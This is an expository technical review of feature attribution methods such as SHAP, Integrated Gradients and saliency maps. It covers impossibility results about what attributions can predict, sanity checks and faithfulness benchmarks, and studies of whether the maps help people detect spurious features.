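$$f(x) = ax^2 - x$$

With $a = 1$, the score at $x = 1$ is 0 and the slope is $2ax - 1 = 1$, so a small increase in $x$ raises the score. At $x = 1.1$, the score is 0.11. If the baseline values are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, their mean is 0 and their mean square is 0.75, so the average score is 0.75. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score minus the average score, which is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. The attribution is negative even though a small increase in the feature raises the score.

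For other values of $a$, the slope at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$ and the attribution is $0.25a - 1$:

| $a$ | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.25 |

The signs disagree whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4. At $a = 4$, the attribution is zero although the slope is 7.

Knowing the score as well as the attribution doesn't help. The function $0.75 - 0.75x$ also has a score of 0 at $x = 1$, an average score of 0.75 and an attribution of −0.75. But raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers its score to −0.075.

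An attribution's sign can also change when the data changes but the model stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), which studies how people respond to explanations of decisions about them, gives the example $g = x_1 - x_2^2$ for a person with $x_1 = 16$ and $x_2 = 4$. The slope for the second feature is −8. If the two features are independent, its Shapley value is the average of $x_2^2$ over the data minus 16. When $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, that average is 13 and the attribution is −3. When it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. In both cases, lowering $x_2$ slightly would raise the person's score.

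### Inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about how the network behaves near the input, for example that a small increase in income raises the score or that it lowers the score. The user chooses between them by applying a decision rule, which may be partly random, to the attributions.

The rule's sensitivity is its probability of answering "raises" when that is true, and its specificity is its probability of answering "lowers" when that is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all the networks for which that answer is true. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. These sum to 1, as they would for any other percentage, so a rule is better than guessing only if its sum is above 1, and a perfect rule has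 a sum of 2.

The functions $x^2 - x$ and $0.75 - 0.75x$ have the same attribution at $x = 1$, so a rule that uses only the attribution must treat them alike. If the rule outputs "raises" with probability $q$, meaning that a small increase in $x$ raises the function's value, it is right with probability $q$ for the first function and $1 - q$ for the second. These probabilities therefore cannot sum to more than 1 if both functions are possible.

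### Why complete and linear methods can fail

The theorem extends this result to networks with many features, for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of its attributions for each function. The theorem also requires that the baseline distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user, and that a network's behaviour inside that neighbourhood does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues call model classes that meet this last condition "moderately rich" and say that neural networks easily qualify.

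The proof idea is to change a network away from the input and leave it alone nearby. For each feature $j$, choose a function $b_j$ that is zero within a distance $\delta$ of the feature's current value $x_j$ and can take other values further away. Then add these functions to the network $f$:

$$F(z) = f(z) + \sum_j b_j(z_j)$$

The new network $F$ has the same score and slopes at $x$, and it responds in the same way to every change smaller than $\delta$. But since $b_j(x_j) = 0$, the attribution of feature $j$ becomes

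$$A_j(F) = A_j(f) - \mathbb{E}[b_j(X_j)]$$

where $X_j$ is a random baseline value. This step uses completeness, linearity and the fact that marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients give nothing to features that a function ignores. Making $b_j$ larger or smaller can produce any attribution for feature $j$ without affecting the other attributions. One can therefore give identical attributions to a network whose score rises with income and one whose score falls, and no rule can tell them apart.

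Adding a single ReLU unit, $-4\max(0, -x)$, to $x^2 - x$ changes the attribution at $x = 1$ from −0.75 to +0.75 without changing the slope there, which is 1. The unit has no effect when $x$ is positive, but it lowers the average score over the baseline values by 1.5.

This problem can arise even if every value between −1.5 and 1.5 is realistic, so keeping to the data manifold does not solve it. The general proof covers only marginal SHAP, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work. But the two are the same when there is only one feature or the features are independent, so these examples apply to both.

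The theorem rules out a guarantee that attributions from methods satisfying completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, predict the network's behaviour. It does not cover methods without these properties. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is too broad because SHAP and Integrated Gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for its attribution method for large models, which deliberately avoids both properties. Avoiding them removes this obstacle but does not by itself make a method predictive.

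### Recourse and spurious features

The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They retrained the network ten times for each dataset and examined 20 test inputs.

They used two common tasks for attribution methods. In algorithmic recourse, the user wants to know how changing a feature would affect the output, as a refused loan applicant might. The obvious rule is to use the attribution's sign. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the output depends on a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark. The obvious rule here is to use the attribution's size, which can fail because a feature with zero attribution can still have a steep slope, as in the example with $a = 4$.

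SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to random guessing at these tasks. The experiments used small samples of inputs, so they give only a rough idea of how common the problem is. But they show that it also occurs in networks that nobody built to mislead.

### Why the gradient works for very small changes

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it does allow users to infer how the network responds to sufficiently small changes. For one feature, if $M$ is the largest curvature (the size of the second derivative) between $x$ and $x + \delta$, then

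$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \delta f'(x) + R, \qquad |R| \le \tfrac{1}{2}M\delta^2$$

The remainder $R$ shrinks faster than the first term as $\delta$ gets smaller. The gradient therefore gives the right direction whenever $|\delta|$ is below $2|f'(x)|/M$.

For the score $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, the slope is 1 and the curvature is 2, so lowering $x$ lowers the score only if the step is smaller than 1. Lowering $x$ by 0.5 reduces the score from 0 to −0.25, as expected from the gradient, but lowering it by 1.5 raises the score to 0.75.

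In a deep network the limit may be much smaller. The ripple from the section on changing the network, $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$, has slopes of up to 10 but a curvature of up to 100,000. Even where the ripple is steepest, the formula guarantees the right direction only for changes smaller than 0.0002, which is too small a range to help an applicant who wants to know about a pay rise.

### Asking the network directly

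Once someone has specified a change, they can make it and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that users should define the task first, and that running the network repeatedly can then outperform many more complicated attribution methods.

Testing one change takes two runs of the network, one on the original application and one on the altered version. If the applicant is interested in a range of changes, such as pay rises of up to 20,000, one can draw random rises from that range and count how many increase the score. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 draws are enough to estimate the proportion to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how many features the network has or how complicated it is. The draws can also include the extra tax that comes with a higher income, so the altered applications stay realistic.

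The answer applies only to the sampled changes, and rare exceptions are easy to miss. If 1% of the pay rises would lower the score, a sample of 185 has about a 16% chance of including none of them. Ruling out every exception requires a limit on how quickly the score can change between the tested points.

Direct queries also require the user to choose which changes to test. An attribution method scores every feature at once, which is part of its appeal when an image has thousands of pixels. Occlusion is already a form of direct query, but it tests the effect of covering part of the image with a grey square, which is seldom the change the user wants to know about.

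### Are trained networks tamer?

One objection to the theorem is that it covers networks that training might never produce. If trained networks vary more smoothly, their attributions could be more useful. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much someone must already know about a function to learn more from an explanation of it.

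They start with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible functions, such as all linear functions. The prediction at $x$ rules out the functions that give a different score there, and the explanation then rules out those that would have had a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}}\big(\sigma_1\, g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n\, g(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

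Here the $x_i$ are random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. The complexity is high if the set always contains a function that fits these random labels well. An informative explanation therefore narrows the range of behaviour still possible at other inputs.

For linear functions, the score and gradient at one input determine the function, so the gradient is informative. It stops being informative if the functions can also have tiny, steep wiggles, because one can then change any of them in a tiny region around $x$ to produce the required gradient without affecting its values at the $n$ random inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof instead changes the function only away from $x$. Without limits on the function, then, a user may learn nothing from a gradient about the effect of larger changes to the input, and nothing from a SHAP value about the effect of small ones.

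Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with small slopes and curvatures |
| Counterfactual | all differentiable functions | functions with a limit on their slope |
| SHAP | all decision trees | decision trees with few levels |

They conclude that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless unless the developer can assure users that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable. This is too strong for the gradient, which correctly gives the effect of a very small change to $x$. That accuracy doesn't count under their definition because the random inputs almost never fall so close to $x$. The set of all differentiable functions is also much larger than the set of networks that a particular training procedure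 is likely to produce from a particular dataset.

Still, an applicant who receives only a score and an explanation cannot check how smooth the network is. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose limits on the network's slopes or curvatures, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. This is another reason to use robust networks. They also note that their results fit the earlier finding that robust image networks have more readable gradients.

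SHAP can give an attribution the wrong sign even when the function is smooth. This happens for $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, although the function's slope stays between −4 and 2 over the baseline values and its curvature is a constant 2. SHAP can still be informative in Günther and colleagues' sense because it narrows down the possible functions, even if its sign does not show which way to change a feature.

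*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs further cases where SHAP scores fail. (A Lipschitz function has a limit on how fast its output can change.) The paper counts a feature as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. It proves that irrelevant features can have non-zero SHAP scores and relevant ones can have scores of zero.

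A model with two features, each either 0 or 1, can show both effects. Suppose it outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, it outputs 2 when the second is 1 and −2 when the second is 0. At the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output. But if all four inputs are equally likely, SHAP gives 0 to the first feature and 0.5 to the second. SHAP credits the second feature for its effect on inputs where the first is 0, although it has no effect while the first is 1.

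### When no such inference is needed

Some uses of attributions do not involve predicting the effect of a change. In the example with $x^2 - x$, the attribution of −0.75 correctly gives the difference between the score and the average score. A lender can use SHAP to divide among the features the difference between an applicant's score and the average, provided nobody treats the result as advice.

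*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness contradicts a local version of sensitivity, the rule that a feature with no effect should get zero, so a complete method cannot describe local effects in every case. For example, the saturated function from the section on gradients, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, is flat at $x = 2$, so a purely local attribution would be zero there, but with a baseline of zero, completeness requires an attribution of 1.

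Attributions can also suggest what to test. When LIME's explanations of the newsgroup classifier highlighted words from message headers, for example, researchers could test the classifier on web pages without those headers. Its accuracy dropped, which was much better evidence of a flaw than the highlighted words alone. An attribution method used this way needs to suggest good candidates often enough to save time, and the theorem does not rule that out.

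### Rankings that change with retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, preprint, May 2026) has a similar-sounding title but addresses a different problem, whether a single ranking of features can be right for every model a training procedure might produce. It proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (strongly correlated) and equally good models rank them differently.

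A faithful ranking puts features in the same order as a model's attributions. A stable ranking is the same for all the models. A complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties; "complete" here does not refer to attributions summing to a difference in score. The proof relies on the Rashomon property. This property holds if, for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second.

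The two thermometers that always agree give essentially the whole proof. A model that uses only $x_1$ and a model that uses only $x_2$ make the same predictions, but their marginal attributions rank the thermometers in opposite orders. Any fixed order without ties must therefore be wrong for one of the models.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The check shows that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but not that real models satisfy it. They also argue in the preprint that the property is inevitable for common training methods, but describe one step of that argument as informal.

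The numerical results depend on further assumptions, which the Lean code includes as axioms. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often a model uses it. For boosted decision trees, where each tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, the axioms imply that the dominant feature in a correlated group is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as each of the others, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but simulations that counted how often the trees used each feature gave 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. Caraker and colleagues accept that the formula is only an order-of-magnitude prediction.

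To estimate how often rankings change in practice, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 datasets (68%), for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10% of the models ranked the two in the opposite order from the majority. A single such pair is enough, so datasets with many features are more likely to count. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

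Neither the survey nor the theorem shows that an attribution is wrong for the network that refused a particular applicant. The survey measured each feature's average importance over many inputs. The theorem compares different models, and Caraker and colleagues state that it describes the set of equally good models, "not a single deployed model". The preprint also misstates Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

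The proposed remedy, DASH, averages SHAP importances over independently trained models, typically 25, and reports ties between features that the data do not distinguish. The average is a more stable account of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may not describe the network that made the decision. Direct queries to that network may correctly show an applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, but the lender may have replaced it with a retrained network by the time the applicant applies again.

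## Whether attributions reflect what the network learned, and how this is tested

An attribution may depend more on the picture than on anything the network learned. Nobody has the true explanation of a trained network's decision, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They randomize the network's weights and check that the attribution changes, or remove the highlighted pixels and check that the prediction changes. They also test attributions on tasks and networks built so that the relevant features are known, and study whether people judge a network better with attributions than without them.

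### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. A map that stays the same after the learned weights are gone cannot reflect what the network learned. They randomized an ImageNet network in 17 steps and also tested smaller networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST.

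In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. A map that depends on the relationship between pictures and labels should look different for these networks than for networks trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, although Grad-CAM's maps scored close to those of the failing methods on one similarity measure. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, produces crisp, detailed maps but failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies such a map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues report that these maps did not change however much of the network they randomised, but this was partly due to a bug. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that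 the bug had kept the maps identical when the early layers were random. After the correction, the guided backpropagation map still did not change when only the last layer was randomised.

Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient had mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution changed little. But the signs of the attributions lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. This gives black pixels zero attribution, so even random gradients produce a digit-shaped map for a digit on a black background. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation. When a network was trained on random labels, the usual form of Integrated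 Gradients kept the digit's structure, while a version without the multiplication looked random.

Convolution can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that computes its score by summing the ReLU outputs of a single 3-by-3 filter across the picture. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to nearby active units. In a uniform area, nearby units are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient changes and the map traces the edge. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, gave maps strikingly similar to those of guided backpropagation.

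### Why some rules ignore the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf explain why several other methods fail as well. Many variants of relevance propagation pass back only positive contributions. If $h_j$ is the activation of a unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from it to unit $i$ in the next layer, each layer multiplies the relevance vector $r$ by a matrix:

$$r_l = Z_l\, r_{l+1}, \qquad (Z_l)_{ji} = \frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij}h_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, w_{ik}h_k)}$$

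These matrices have no negative entries, and multiplying many of them together removes almost all information about where the relevance started. Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes 75% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 25% to the other unit in that layer. Relevance that starts entirely at the first unit becomes (0.75, 0.25) one layer down, while relevance that starts entirely at the second becomes (0.25, 0.75). After ten layers, the two vectors are (0.5005, 0.4995) and (0.4995, 0.5005). The map is then almost the same whichever class it is meant to explain.

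The paper proves that under mild conditions such a product approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers, which distinguish between the classes, can then change only the scale or sign of the map. To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with pairs of random vectors and followed each pair back towards the input. Across 200 images, almost all the modified rules brought the pairs to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, one popular rule gave nearly identical maps for the two classes.

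The basic relevance rule from the section on gradients avoids this problem because it keeps negative values and corresponds to Input × Gradient in this setting. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences between the activations for the input and those for a reference input, also avoids it. Its positive and negative relevance can affect each other, and when the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. PatternAttribution converged even though it had passed both of Kindermans and colleagues' tests with shifted data, so passing one test of this kind is little evidence that a method will pass another.

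Sixt and colleagues accept that such maps can still be useful where local detail is enough, as in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. The disease affects the whole brain, so there is no competing object to confuse with the evidence. But a map that doesn't depend on the network's last layer can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of a sanity check depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both cover that object. The paper therefore combines two items in each picture, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct item for each trained network, and both gave visibly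 different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that the sanity checks give no reason to prefer either method.

This result is consistent with the analysis of the last layers. Networks that learn different tasks also differ in their early layers, so a method can distinguish the networks without using the later layers. The cat and the spaniel are a harder case because a single network distinguishes them using the same early layers.

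Another difficulty arises when the network is scrambled from the last layer backwards, the procedure that *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) criticises. Lower layers that are still trained may respond strongly to the object. The scrambled network's score then still depends on the object, and a faithful map would show this. It is therefore unclear how much a good map should change at each step.

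The test is also easy to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies Input × Gradient so that the shape of a handwritten 3 disappears from the map of a network trained on random labels. This removes the visible problem, but a map of pure noise generated from the network's weights would explain nothing and still change completely each time the weights were scrambled.

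### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers usually rank attribution methods by testing whether the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction. A deletion test removes pixels or patches from highest to lowest attribution and records the probability of the class after each step. If the pixel ranking is good, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better.

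Both tests share the weakness of the removal methods, because they evaluate a map by the network's response to images with parts removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much this matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The study tested attribution methods on 116 scans with four kinds of removal. Two replaced pixels with black or white values outside the brightness range of the test set, and a third used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged and made the transformer ignore the removed patches.

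| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

These are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers with the gradient of the class, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful. With black patches, no method clearly beats removing patches in random order, because any black patch disturbs the network so much that its position hardly matters. With attention masking, the same maps do far better than random.

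Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the best method changes with the replacement. The evidence for this is weaker. The ranking of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout changes between rows, but their confidence intervals overlap in every row. The network was also only moderately accurate, at 57%, although a faithful attribution should describe a weak network as well as it describes a strong one.

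In another comparison, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes to compare it fairly with some transformer methods, which produce a single map per scan, whatever the class. With attention masking, averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the 0.512 of a random order. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using maps specific to the class being explained.

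Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, object that the standard curves check only one question, "why this class?". Someone may instead want to know why a network chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu", and a map of general dog features would be a poor answer even if removing those features destroyed the husky score. They propose removing the regions that supposedly favour the husky and measuring how far the shih-tzu's probability rises above the husky's:

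$$\text{contrastive score} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[\,f_{\text{shih-tzu}}(x_\alpha) - f_{\text{husky}}(x_\alpha)\,\big]$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the picture without the top fraction $\alpha$ of the highlighted pixels, and AUC is the area under the curve as $\alpha$ grows. Elisha and colleagues use black masks but report the same trends with blur, noise and other replacements. This seems to contradict the MRI result. One possible reason is that ordinary photographs contain black pixels, whereas the black in the MRI study lay outside the normal range of the data.

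A meaningless map can do well on some scores of this kind. Average Drop measures how much confidence the network loses when given only the highlighted parts of a picture. A map that highlights the whole picture causes no loss, so it gets the best possible score. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tested meaningless maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. A map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored misleadingly well on Average Drop. It did so too on a composite score that adds a penalty for large maps and a check that the map stays similar when recomputed on the masked picture.

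### Removing pixels and training again

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of strange inputs with remove-and-retrain, a benchmark that Bordt and colleagues and Shah and colleagues later used or adapted. It trains a new network on pictures without their highest-ranked pixels, so pictures with holes are no longer unfamiliar inputs. If accuracy still drops, the removed pixels must have carried information that the rest of the picture lacks.

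The most common methods did badly. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking, according to Sixt and colleagues' account of the benchmark. The exceptions were SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from noisy copies of a picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Methods that learn which regions to mask can also do well. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), accuracy fell steeply as more of the pixels highlighted by two such methods were removed.

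But the benchmark tests a network that did not make the original prediction. Suppose a network uses only the first of the two thermometers that always agree. A correct attribution ranks the first reading highest, so the benchmark removes that reading. The new network learns to use the second thermometer, its accuracy does not fall, and the correct attribution appears worthless. Photographs contain many such duplicates. An attribution that covers all the duplicates would score better, even if the original network used only one.

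The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. Suppose a method marks exactly the strokes of each handwritten digit, and the benchmark replaces them with the average grey of the data. This leaves a grey digit on a black background, which the new network can read almost as easily as a white one, so an accurate map again gets a bad score. The low scores for Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation are therefore weaker evidence against them than they seem. The benchmark also scores the two similarly, although only guided backpropagation ignores the last layer.

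ROAD, short for "remove and debias", goes back to the original network and makes the holes harder to see. It fills each removed pixel with a blend of its surroundings plus a little noise. It then compares two orders of removal. If $x^{\text{least}}_k$ is the picture without the fraction $k$ of pixels that rank lowest, and $x^{\text{most}}_k$ is the picture without those that rank highest, the score is

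$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\Big(f(x^{\text{least}}_k) - f(x^{\text{most}}_k)\Big)$$

Domeniconi and colleagues removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. Removing the pixels a map ranks as unimportant should leave the class probability high, and removing those it ranks as important should lower it, so a good map gets a high score. In their test, ROAD gave the meaningless maps low scores. ROAD requires less computation than retraining and tests the network being explained, but a photograph with smooth patches is still unrealistic. It also considers only the order of the pixels, so a map that gives one region nearly all the credit can score the same as a map that spreads the credit widely.

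### A watermark that may or may not matter

Researchers can avoid removal altogether if they already know which features a network should use. In the watermark study mentioned earlier in connection with suppressor variables, Clark and colleagues trained three sets of networks to tell cats from dogs. In one, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful shortcut. In another, half of each had it, and in the last, none did. The networks' ability to rank dogs above cats (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) confirms that only the first set relied on the shortcut:

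| Watermarks in training | Tested with the shortcut | Tested with half of each class marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The researchers then gave every network the same test pictures, once with the watermark and once without. For each of five attribution methods, they divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whatever the network had learned. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or as an irrelevant mark explained only 2% to 3%.

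Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience drives attributions largely independently of the model, which overstates the independence. Networks trained without watermarks gave them more attribution than the other networks did. When these networks were compared with those trained with watermarks on half of each class, training explained 10% to 33% of the variation in attribution. This makes sense, because a network can learn to disregard a mark only if the mark appears in its training data. The last row of the table shows that an unfamiliar mark affected the predictions, so highlighting it in the networks trained without watermarks was not necessarily a mistake.

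The comparison between the first two rows counts most against the maps. The networks in the second row performed equally well on every test set, so they had learned not to be misled by the watermark. Yet their maps were barely distinguishable from those of networks that depended on it, and someone looking for shortcuts needs to tell the two kinds of network apart.

Brightness accounts for part of the effect. Reversing the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark, left the pictures unchanged, and the networks performed about as well. Two methods still gave the watermark more attribution than the same area without it. Gradient SHAP and one form of relevance propagation now gave it less, and Integrated Gradients did so in two of the three training conditions. This is the fixed baseline problem again. With zero as the baseline, a bright watermark is far from it under the original code and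 close to it under the reversed one. A similar experiment brightened or darkened whole pictures of animals and vehicles. All methods but one gave more attribution to lightness in brighter pictures, regardless of what lightness had meant in training.

The study ignored the signs of the attributions, which changed most in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. Signed maps might have separated the networks better.

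### Pictures with a known answer

Domeniconi and colleagues tested evaluation scores on images where the correct attribution was known. They pasted small coloured shapes onto crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class, and trained networks to classify the shape. The background gave no information about the class, so the correct attribution lay within the shape. They ran ten attribution methods and checked which evaluation scores agreed best with the true location. Average Drop agreed least, and their own score, ARCC, agreed best. ARCC combines ROAD with the penalty for large maps and the check for self-consistency.

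On FunnyBirds, another artificial dataset with known answers, ARCC was no better than ROAD alone. ARCC's lead on the first dataset may be partly because some of the objects there are very small, which favours any score that rewards compact maps. The known answer is also only approximate, because a network might recognise a triangle by one corner, and an attribution that marked just that corner would be faithful but would match the outline badly.

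### Networks with known logic

Setting every weight of a network by hand removes this last doubt. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 graph networks, which process molecules by passing messages between bonded atoms. Each network detects one small group of atoms, and none made an error on its millions of test molecules. If an attribution ranks an atom outside the group above one inside it, the mistake cannot come from the network.

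An atom whose features are all zero can neither send nor receive messages in these networks, so zero really does mean "absent", as it does not for pixels. The researchers tried two final steps for each network. One of them is

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_i)\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is at least 1 if atom $i$ has detected the group and 0 if it has not. The output is 1 as soon as one atom detects it. It is also flat there, so the gradient and Input × Gradient were no better than chance. Integrated Gradients was the most successful method, with a perfect ranking of atoms in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks.

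Its failures are instructive. It ranked atoms imperfectly in about 15% of molecules for one group, and in two molecules for another. In one of those two, a carbon atom outside the group received more credit than a nitrogen atom inside it, even though fading the carbon in or out on its own never changed the output. A function with two features reproduces the effect:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min\big(1,\; x_1(1 + x_2)\big)$$

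For real inputs, each feature is 0 or 1, and the output equals $x_1$ in all four cases, so the second feature has no effect. But on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features take the same fractional value $\alpha$, and the score is $\alpha + \alpha^2$ until it reaches 1 at about $\alpha = 0.62$. Before that point, raising the second feature raises the score, so Integrated Gradients assigns 0.19 to the second feature and 0.81 to the first. Shapley values with the same baseline are 0 for the second feature and 1 for the first, because they are computed only from inputs where each feature is fully on or off.

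The researchers then deliberately made the problem worse by rewriting one network with extra layers that pass redundant signals between neighbouring atoms. Its outputs for real molecules stayed the same, but the share of molecules that Integrated Gradients ranked perfectly fell from 100% to 7.6%. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two networks give different outputs for fractional atoms. But fractional atoms do not exist, so this is an example of what Anders and colleagues argued, that two networks can agree on every realistic input and still receive different explanations.

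No method did well on another hand-written network, built from a more standard type of layer. This network detects whether a molecule contains both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. Integrated Gradients did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules. It gave the oxygen no attribution because the network happens to represent oxygen internally as a vector of zeros, the same as an absent atom.

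Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods. It proves that a failure can occur and shows the cause, but its hand-set weights may be very different from trained ones. How often these failures occur in trained networks is unknown.

### Whether people judge networks better

A faithful attribution map may still not help the people who use it. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, most students stopped trusting a classifier after LIME highlighted the snow. But because the students saw only a bad classifier, the experiment did not test whether the explanations would also have made them distrust a good one.

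The watermark study suggests that this matters. An inspector who rejected every network whose map highlights the watermark would catch the networks that used it as a shortcut, but would also reject those that had learned to disregard it. In Bilodeau and colleagues' hypothesis test, the sensitivity would be near 1 and the specificity near 0, which is no better than guessing.

A fair test therefore needs sound networks as well as flawed ones, and participants who don't know the flaw in advance. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in training pictures to produce networks that verifiably relied on them. They found explanations ineffective at revealing a cue that the user did not already suspect, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also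 point to a cue that the network did not use. The failure to reveal unsuspected cues is serious because that is where attributions would be most valuable. A user who already suspects a watermark can test for it without them, by adding one to some pictures and running the network again.

Asking people which map they prefer is easier, but it doesn't test whether the map reflects what the network learned. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a network that detects tumours by a small cross that happens to appear on every positive X-ray. A map that highlights the cross is correct, but a user who expects to see a tumour would call it bad. Poolpol and colleagues see the same risk in hospitals. They cite work by Wollek and colleagues in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful, and point out that clinicians mostly want to know whether a map matches plausible signs of disease. The students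 in Bordt and colleagues' study were also judging appearance when they chose the more structured map.

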